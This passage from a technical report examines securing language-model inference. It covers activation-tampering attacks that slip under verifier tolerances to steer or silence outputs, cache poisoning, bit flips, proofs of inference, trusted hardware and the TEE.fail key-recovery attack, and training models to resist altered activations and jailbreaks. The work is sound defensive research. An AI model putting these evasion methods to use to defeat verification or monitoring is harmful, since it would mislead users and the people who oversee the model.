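A cheating worker puts a tiny value in a spare channel at the first layer and computes everything else correctly. If each layer's tolerance is δ, the value can be as large as δ and still pass. To move an output score anywhere between −*R* and *R* in a network with *k* layers, the last layer needs the weight

$$M = \frac{2R}{\delta\, g^{k-2}}$$

With *R* = 20, δ = 0.001, *g* = 2 and *k* = 20, the tiny value doubles 18 times:

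0.001 × 2¹⁸ ≈ 262.

A weight of about 0.15 then turns 262 into a shift of 40, enough to move a score from one end of the range to the other. A weight of this size doesn't look suspicious, and every layer passes its check.

The proof concerns networks built to be vulnerable, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models can be steered this way. Zamir replies that the model's supplier may be the attacker. Audits mostly test a model's behaviour, and the altered network behaves identically to the original until someone uses the spare channels. A supplier could publish a model that passes these tests and later exploit it as a worker.

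Yao and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion than Zamir or Shi and colleagues. They found that honest errors didn't grow steadily with depth, and that the changes their system allows don't naturally build up. The lack of steady growth is weak evidence, because honest errors point in random directions and an attacker's don't. The failure of the attacks they tried is stronger evidence, but they ran their models in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits. Hush-Up used BF16, which has only 7, so a single rounding error can be about 65,000 times larger. A verifier for BF16 has to allow much more variation, which probably explains a large part of the disagreement. The TAO results in the table also come from Shi and colleagues' own version of TAO's checks.

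### Can verifiers reduce the tolerance?

Shi and colleagues suggest replaying each worker's layers from the input it actually received, as VeriLLM does. This should protect honest workers, because they computed correctly on whatever reached them. But it wouldn't expose the attacker, whose own change is still within the tolerance, so a system that made only these separate checks might accept the whole run. Storing the full hidden states for replay also takes far more space than storing fingerprints.

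Removing the tolerance would solve the problem more completely. Zamir notes that if every layer passes an exact check, the final answer must be right too. *DiFR* describes software that always performs additions in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. A verifier with the same model, software and type of card can then require identical results, which rules out Hush-Up.

A company with uniform servers could adopt this, though computation would be somewhat slower. It is harder for volunteers with different cards, although a network could group identical cards and check each group separately. Switching to FP32 would shrink the tolerance without requiring identical cards, but it would double the size of the weights and of every message between workers.

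When a verifier has to tolerate some error, it needs to estimate both the error's initial size and how far it could spread through the later layers. Zamir points to a recent cryptographic protocol that tracks this spread, though only for particular kinds of calculation.

Repeated failures could also help identify an attacker. If every chain that includes one worker keeps returning empty answers while other chains work normally, that worker is the obvious suspect, even if each of its activations passes the check. An attacker could avoid suspicion by silencing only a few requests, but would then do less damage.

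## Can proofs or trusted hardware guarantee correct activations?

A cryptographic proof can show that every activation behind an answer is exactly right, so an attacker has no error margin to exploit. But the proof covers only a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and the leading recent systems take roughly 40 to 95 times as long to produce a proof as to run the model. Trusted hardware slows a well-configured server by only 1% to 3%, but customers have to trust the chip maker, and an operator who can open the machine may be able to defeat the protection.

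### What a proof of inference shows

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. It then sends a proof with each answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without having the weights or rerunning the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights, so companies can use such proofs for closed models.

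A check devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s shows how a verifier can avoid repeating the work. Suppose a worker claims that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

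and suppose the worker reports 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), but the worker's matrix gives (41, 94), so the verifier rejects it. With *r* = (1, 0), the verifier would have missed the error, because that vector ignores the second column. If each entry of *r* is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time, and 20 independent tests reduce that to less than one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product.

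Freivalds' check requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, and it doesn't cover the rest of a layer. Rahimi and Khalaj (2025), in *Range-Arithmetic*, note that one proof system based on it, ValidCNN, can't directly handle rounding or simple non-linear functions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the techniques that newer systems combine:

- Commitments fix the weights and activations before the prover learns which random values the verifier will use.
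- The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 short rounds.
- Lookup arguments show that each input and output of a non-linear function appears together in an agreed table.

These checks are exact, so they rule out attacks like Hush-Up, which hides its changes among ordinary rounding differences. Solberg (2026) proves in *Sable* that each step of the computation has only one acceptable result for a given input, so even the smallest change to an activation invalidates the proof. In tests on small models, the verifier rejected a forgery in which one intermediate value was off by one. Solberg estimates that an attacker would need about 2¹⁰³ attempts to get a false answer accepted.

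### How long does a proof take?

zkLLM and zkGPT were two early proof systems for language models. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed zkGPT to let customers detect a provider that secretly uses a smaller model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which runs on a much larger model than the earlier systems did. The table uses figures from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues.

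| System | Model and number of parameters | Tokens processed | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | Not stated | 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor | Not given |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds on an A100 | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | One batch of 24 prompts, 1,024 each | 223 seconds on an H100 for the whole batch | 18.8 MB per request |

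FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than it would if the model used all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for a smaller zkLLM run, on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster graphics card. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. But checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and it is too large to send with every reply. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a few values derived from the weights. A client could reconstruct the whole model after about 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for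 auditing open models.

FlashProve hides the weights. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof normally covers only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. It takes that text as given, so it wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with the activations that produced earlier parts of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve would also accept a reply that someone had cut short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choice of words and the decision to stop.

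Much of the time a proof takes doesn't depend on the length of the text, so short requests take the most time per token to prove. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for two GPT-2 models took only about 1.8 times as long when the input increased from 4 to 32 tokens.

Some systems save time by proving only a sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one such run on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the activations in under 6 milliseconds and then checks only the values along a path through the network. Sampling works well against a provider that might swap the whole model, because almost any sample would reveal the swap. It is much weaker against activation tampering, which may affect only one layer. A verifier that checked 8 of a model's 80 layers at random would miss a change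 to a single layer 90% of the time.

### What does whole-number arithmetic leave unproved?

These proofs use whole numbers because each step of a proof must have one correct result, and ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. In the method Rahimi and Khalaj describe, the prover multiplies each number by a power of two and rounds after each multiplication. With a scale of 256, for example, 1.5 becomes 384 and 0.25 becomes 64. Their product is 24,576, and dividing by 256 gives 96, which represents 0.375.

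The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime number. If the prime were 7, for example, 3 + 5 would equal 1 instead of 8. A dishonest prover could exploit this to pass off a wrong total as correct, so Solberg proves that no value in Sable's calculations can grow large enough to wrap around.

The resulting proof does not apply to the original model. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. It scores 81.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 88.6%. FlashProve's version picks a different token from its original 6.8% or 9.4% of the time, depending on the text.

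A provider has to serve the whole-number version of the model to everyone who wants a proof, so customers need to know how accurate it is. If the provider served the original model and proved the whole-number version afterwards, the proof would fail because the two would soon produce different words.

The proof also doesn't show that the prompt is the one the customer intended. If a provider adds a hidden instruction, it can still prove that the model ran correctly on the longer prompt. With Sable, the customer has to see the full sequence of tokens to catch this, which is a problem for companies that keep their system prompts secret.

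### What does trusted hardware protect?

A trusted execution environment protects a computation while it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines Intel's protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's confidential mode. The Intel processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has, and it detects changes to that memory. The hardware also encrypts the data and commands sent between the processor and the GPUs.

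Before sending a prompt, the customer can ask for attestation. The processor signs a measurement of the software it loaded, the GPU provides its own report, and the customer checks both against the manufacturers' keys. The customer also has to know what the measurement should be. Attestation covers only what was loaded at launch, so if the measured software can load plugins later, it has to check them itself.

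Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with protection on and off. The machine had eight B200s, which are recent data-centre GPUs.

| Workload | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, with one standard set-up | 35–39% |
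| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, the GPUs calculate as fast as before, but each command sent to them takes about 12 microseconds longer. Software that sends commands one by one incurs this delay well over a hundred times for every token, but software that records the whole sequence in advance can launch it with a single command. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a slowdown of 4% to 8% on the older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) adds that a larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so an operator may need spare capacity.

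On the B200 machine, the hardware also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which protects hidden states when a model is split across GPUs in one machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between machines, such as sending a KV cache from a prefill server to a decode server, and say these are harder to handle in confidential mode. Those transfers, and any shared cache store, still need their own protection.

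Jin and colleagues run the model on ordinary GPUs and use protected hardware only to check parts of the computation. The provider commits to the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers. The customer later picks some of these groups at random, and a protected processor recomputes them. This lets a customer audit a closed model without seeing its weights, and the protected memory has to hold only a few layers at a time. However, the comparison allows for rounding differences, so a small enough change could still pass.

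### Can an operator break into the hardware?

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access can defeat this protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a small circuit board between the processor and its DDR5 memory to record the encrypted data they exchange. They built the equipment for less than $1,000. The encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

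Some of those keys sign attestation reports. An operator who has one can run any software on a server, with full access to the activations, and forge a report that the server is protected. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode, even without breaking the GPU's own encryption, because the mode's guarantee depends partly on the processor's report.

The attacker needs to open the machine and also control its system software. A remote customer can't do this, and a technician at a large cloud company would risk being noticed. Someone who owns the machine, such as a participant in a volunteer network, could do it much more easily. Intel and AMD don't design their products to stop physical attacks of this kind. A customer can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from machines known to be in a particular data centre, but must then trust its operator.

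In VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues also warn about side channels, which let an attacker infer secret data from signals such as small differences in timing. A side channel doesn't change activations directly, but one that exposed a signing key could serve the same purpose as TEE.fail. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA restricts precise timers in confidential mode because of side channels. They measured only speed, not how well the protection resists attack.

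### Which attackers does each method stop?

The table assumes that the proof covers the whole answer and that the customer checks the proof or attestation report properly.

| Attacker or fault | Proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or intruder who controls the ordinary system software | Detects a changed answer | Blocks access |
| Operator who can attach equipment to the machine | Detects a changed answer | May fail |
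| Customer who exploits a flaw in the serving software | Detects a changed answer | May fail |
| Bit flip in the processor's memory | Detects a changed answer | Designed to detect it |
| Bit flip in the GPU's memory | Detects a changed answer | Uncertain |
| Malicious model file | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

A proof can detect many kinds of tampering because it doesn't depend on what happened inside the server. For example, if two prompts have the same hash and the server loads the wrong KV cache as a result, the answer won't match what the committed model computes from the real prompt. Trusted hardware, however, would run the same flawed caching software as written and still produce a valid attestation report.

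But an AI agent may act on a corrupted answer before the proof is ready. At Sable's speed, the agent would have to wait more than a minute after getting the answer to check it. Trusted hardware instead tries to prevent the tampering.

The GPU's memory is the least certain case. Asad and Grunseid describe data there as encrypted and protected against changes, but every encrypted boundary they list is a connection to or between GPUs. Their study therefore doesn't show that confidential mode would stop a Rowhammer attack on the GPU's own memory.

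Neither proofs nor trusted hardware can establish that the model itself is trustworthy. If a company commits to a model with an architectural backdoor, a valid proof shows only that the model, including its backdoor, ran correctly, and attestation shows only that the server loaded the expected file.

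## Should models be trained to withstand altered activations?

Training can make a model's refusals harder to break by altering its activations, but the evidence mainly covers alterations like those used in the training. That evidence is a weak basis for a security requirement, because most attackers who can write to activations can make changes of any size. The better reasons for this training, and for testing a model before release by attacking its activations, mostly concern attackers who use prompts.

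### An attack inside the training loop

Latent adversarial training repeats two steps. An inner search looks for the change to the hidden states that makes the model behave worst, within a fixed limit on its size. An outer update then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, give an objective that amounts to

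$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta(h) + \lambda \max_{\lVert d\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(h+d)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *h* for the hidden states at the chosen layer and *d* for the change. The loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the desired one, ε limits the length of *d*, and λ sets how much the attacked case counts. 𝔼 is the average over the training examples.

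The inner search usually moves *d* a little in the direction that raises the loss, then shrinks it if it exceeds a length limit. With a limit of 0.5, a change of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, would be halved to (0.3, 0.4). He and colleagues estimate that eight such steps take about two-thirds of the training computation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 steps and a maximum length of 6. A change of length 6, spread evenly over a hidden state of 4,096 values, moves each value by about 0.09.

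This search can miss the worst change, so the training doesn't guarantee that the model is safe against every change within the limit. A weak search also produces a weak defence. To save computation, He and colleagues ran the search on a copy of the model with some of its feed-forward units removed. An attack on the trained model succeeded 26% of the time when the copy kept all its units, 33% when it lacked a quarter of them, and 89% when it lacked half.

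### How well does it resist activation attacks?

Few studies have attacked the activations of a model after this training. In one that did, the trained model was slightly less resistant than the original. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with changes to the hidden states at layer 4, and one trained with changes to the input vectors. They calculated each version's refusal direction and removed it from the hidden states at every layer and token, then tested the models with 520 harmful requests.

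| Version of Llama 2 7B | Requests it still refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% |
| Trained with altered hidden states | 16.9% |
| Trained with altered input vectors | 38.1% |

The gap between the first two could be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't help against this attack. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the training concentrated refusal into fewer directions, which would make the signal easier to find and remove. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts in the model trained on altered hidden states, compared with about 54% in the original.

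The same model did resist refusal directions taken from the other two versions somewhat better. That could help against an attacker who has only a related public model, but not against one who has the weights of the model itself. The study covered a single model from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

Xing and colleagues trained a model against their own attack, which blends the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. They recalculated the blends as the weights changed, so that the model was trained against attacks on its current version rather than an outdated one. They tested resistance only to that attack, and they acknowledge that the effect on ordinary use would need to be measured separately.

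### Training on random noise

Gu and colleagues, who introduced the Activation Steering Attack, propose Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, which needs less compute because it has no inner search. They collected 4,862 cases in which random noise at some layer turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. For each case, they added fresh noise at the same layer and trained the model to give its original safe answer. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones, choosing the proportions so that accuracy on a common-sense test fell by no more than about five percentage points.

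The table shows results for three chat models on the cases held back for testing. The attack figures are for each model's most vulnerable layer, before and after training.

| Model | Successful attacks | Maths accuracy | Common-sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

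Llama-3.1-8B improved least, probably in part because its final version took only 10% of its weights from the trained model, compared with 50% for the other two.

The training itself takes very little compute. Twenty steps on Llama-3.1-8B took 57 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 54 seconds for the same examples without noise. These times don't include finding the successful attacks.

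*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, said the gains came "without compromising general capabilities". That was too strong, since some models lost four or five points on a test. The 2026 version is also more cautious about the defence. Training lowered the attack's success across the whole model, but the most vulnerable layer moved, from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen, and Gu and colleagues warn that this could become a game of "whack-a-mole".

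The reported tests also use the same kind of random noise as the training. They don't show whether the trained models resist the stronger, gradient-based version of the attack, which an attacker with the weights could use instead.

### Which attackers face a limit?

Even a perfect guarantee for small changes is useful only if something stops the attacker from making large ones. The settings covered so far differ greatly in this respect.

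| Attacker | Limit on the change | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker under replay verification | Under 1% of the hidden state's length in Shi and colleagues' tests | The verifier's tolerance |
| Author of a steering plugin | None in the eight tools that Yan and colleagues audited | Nothing, unless the operator adds a cap |
| Attacker who flips one bit | One stored number, but possibly by a huge amount | The number format and the weak cells in memory |
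| User who poisons a shared cache | Only values that the model could compute from some text | The model's own layers |
| Operator with full control | None | Nothing |

The worker under verification fits the assumption best. Shi and colleagues showed that such a worker can silence a model with changes that stay within the tolerance, so a model that withstood every change of that size would be protected against a real attack. The training described above might not achieve this. Gu and colleagues scale their noise to the same mean and spread as the hidden state, which gives it the same length as the hidden state, more than 100 times the size allowed to the worker. Random changes as small as the worker's are already harmless, so the model would need training against carefully chosen ones. The worker can also take up to 400 steps to find a harmful change, while the training recipes use 8 or 16.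 Training a model to keep refusing harmful requests also may not teach it to keep generating text when an attacker tries to silence it.

An operator could limit what plugins do by having the serving software reject any change to the activations above a certain length. The model could then be trained to withstand changes within that limit, while the software blocks larger ones. But a plugin that can run its own code could remove the limit.

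The formula doesn't fit bit flips well because it limits the total length of the change, and flipping a high exponent bit can push a single number far outside any limit used in training. A range check could catch the largest errors, but an attacker could choose flips that keep values within the normal range, as Coalson and colleagues did with weights.

The keys and values in a poisoned cache can be far from the correct ones yet look normal, as in HijackKV, because the model computed them from real text. It is hard to train a model to ignore such values, because it has to use the same kind of information in every conversation that nobody has tampered with.

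### Installing a different conversation

There is also a more basic argument against relying on training. Suppose *f* stands for a model's lower layers and *g* for its upper layers, so the output for a prompt *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). An attacker replaces *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x′*), the hidden states from a conversation in which the model is already complying with a harmful request. The upper layers now compute

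$$g(f(x'))$$

which is exactly what they would compute in that other conversation. No training can make them respond differently, because the numbers they receive are identical.

The same reasoning limits how large a guarantee can be. Suppose the model should give different answers to *x* and *x′*, and their hidden states are a distance *D* apart. If the model kept each answer for every change up to length *r*, then

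$$r < \frac{D}{2}$$

A request about making a book and one about making a bomb differ by a single word, so their hidden states may be fairly close at some layers. If the two requests need different answers, a model can't be trained to withstand every change to either state that is as large as half the distance between them, because the point halfway between the states would have to produce both answers.

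The argument against training is strongest when the attacker replaces everything the upper layers can use, and keeps doing so. Replacing the prompt's hidden states at one layer leaves the real prompt in the KV caches of the layers below. The model uses those caches to process each new token, so information about the real request returns during decode unless the attacker intervenes again or replaces the lower caches too. In cache experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic, which suggests that this effect matters. Training might therefore help against an attacker who controls only one stage of a split model or a few tokens.

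The attacker also needs a compliant conversation to copy. If a model refused a harmful request in every context, even after someone had written the first words of its answer, there would be none to copy. Training that makes refusals more consistent therefore leaves the attacker fewer useful states to install. The attacker could still force the model to recite a text, as Fort did, but only one they already had, which wouldn't help someone looking for dangerous instructions.

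An outsider who wants to deceive a user has a much easier task. Models legitimately write false statements in some conversations, for example in fiction or when a teacher asks for wrong answers for a quiz. The attacker can install the hidden states from one of those conversations, and a developer can't train the behaviour away without making the model less useful. Replaying the real prompt on a trusted copy would reveal the substitution, because the verifier has information that the upper layers lack.

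### Resistance to prompts and fine-tuning

The best results for latent adversarial training come from tests that left the finished model's activations unaltered. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues directed the search for activation changes during training towards specific harmful answers instead of just away from good ones. They altered activations at four layers at once and combined this with similar training on the input vectors.

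Llama-3-8B produced harmful text 49% of the time when attackers wrote the start of its answer. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, and the combined method to 7%. The combined method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama 3 results don't show how much of the improvement came from altering hidden states and how much from altering input vectors.

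Sheshadri and colleagues also removed five backdoors from the weights of other models without knowing the triggers. But they found the method hard to configure and tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

In 2026, He and colleagues found similar benefits for models that classify text. On film reviews, an attack that adds a carefully chosen string of words fooled an undefended Llama-3.1-8B 97% of the time. Latent adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, while accuracy fell from 98% to 95%. Training on attacks made of actual words reduced the success rate only to 58% and took more than 22 times as much computation per step. This makes latent adversarial training attractive to a developer whose main concern is attacks through prompts.

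Researchers still use it for that purpose. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a short version, with 60 training steps, to stop models from leaking information. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a related method, which also works on activations, to make models resist jailbreak prompts and prompt injection.

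The evidence that such training protects against fine-tuning is much weaker. In the 2024 study, researchers removed hazardous knowledge from models, a process called unlearning, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. This restored an average of 75% of the lost test score, or 60% when the unlearning had included latent adversarial training. A user with their own copy of the model could still recover most of the removed knowledge.

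Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found no benefit from adding training against altered activations to one unlearning method on Llama-3-8B. After the most effective attack on the weights or activations, the model scored 64% on a test of hazardous biology with this training and 57% without it. It had scored 70% before unlearning, and guessing would give 25%.

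Only one of the eight methods tested, Tamper Attack Resistance, largely withstood fine-tuning, and it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. The methods that kept the model useful all failed within 16 training steps. Dozens of defences have been proposed, but *TamperBench* (2026) still describes safeguards as fragile.

### Attacking activations to test a model

A developer can also attack activations to find weaknesses, even if no outsider could make the same attack. Che and colleagues compare this to building design, where engineers plan for loads several times greater than they expect. Testers can't try every prompt, so a model may be able to give much worse answers than any they find. Changing activations or weights can expose harmful abilities that testing with prompts missed.

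One study tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. It used five kinds of prompt attack and six attacks on the activations or weights against each version. The activation attacks had to make the same change for every question, so that a high score would reflect knowledge still in the model and not answers supplied by the attacker.

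Models that did badly under activation attacks also tended to do badly under prompt attacks. Adding results from attacks on activations and weights improved predictions of a model's worst result under prompts, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Fine-tuning gave the most cautious estimate, recovering at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 model versions.

These results support testing beyond prompts, but the case for activation attacks in particular is less certain. Removing some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text were the clearest remaining predictors of how well the UK AI Security Institute's own secret prompt attacks worked. In a separate test of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no reliable link between the success of tampering and the success of their ordinary prompt attacks, though nine models are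 too few to rule one out. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a commercial attack that runs over several turns.

### Would a requirement make sense?

Supporters of a requirement can point out that activations may change without an attacker. Operators steer models to adjust their tone or language, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that this can accidentally weaken refusals. A model that kept refusing harmful requests under moderate steering would protect both honest operators and the public. The simplest form of this training also takes few resources, and a developer that already wants better resistance to adversarial prompts may get some of this protection with little extra work.

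Sceptics can reply that passing the test would give people false reassurance about attackers with full control of a model, who have other ways to misuse it. Any loss of accuracy from the training would affect every user. The Llama 2 results also suggest that a model could pass a test based on other models' steering vectors and still be easy to attack with its own.

The sceptics have the better argument against a general requirement that models withstand altered activations, because nobody has shown how a useful model could meet it. Requiring developers to test their models and report the results would be easier to justify. The report would need to state the size of the changes, which layers were changed and how much effort went into searching for harmful changes, since a result for random noise is weak evidence about changes in a chosen direction. If a developer found that a model still refused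 after chosen changes of 1% but not after changes of 10%, an operator could use those figures to cap the size of steering vectors.
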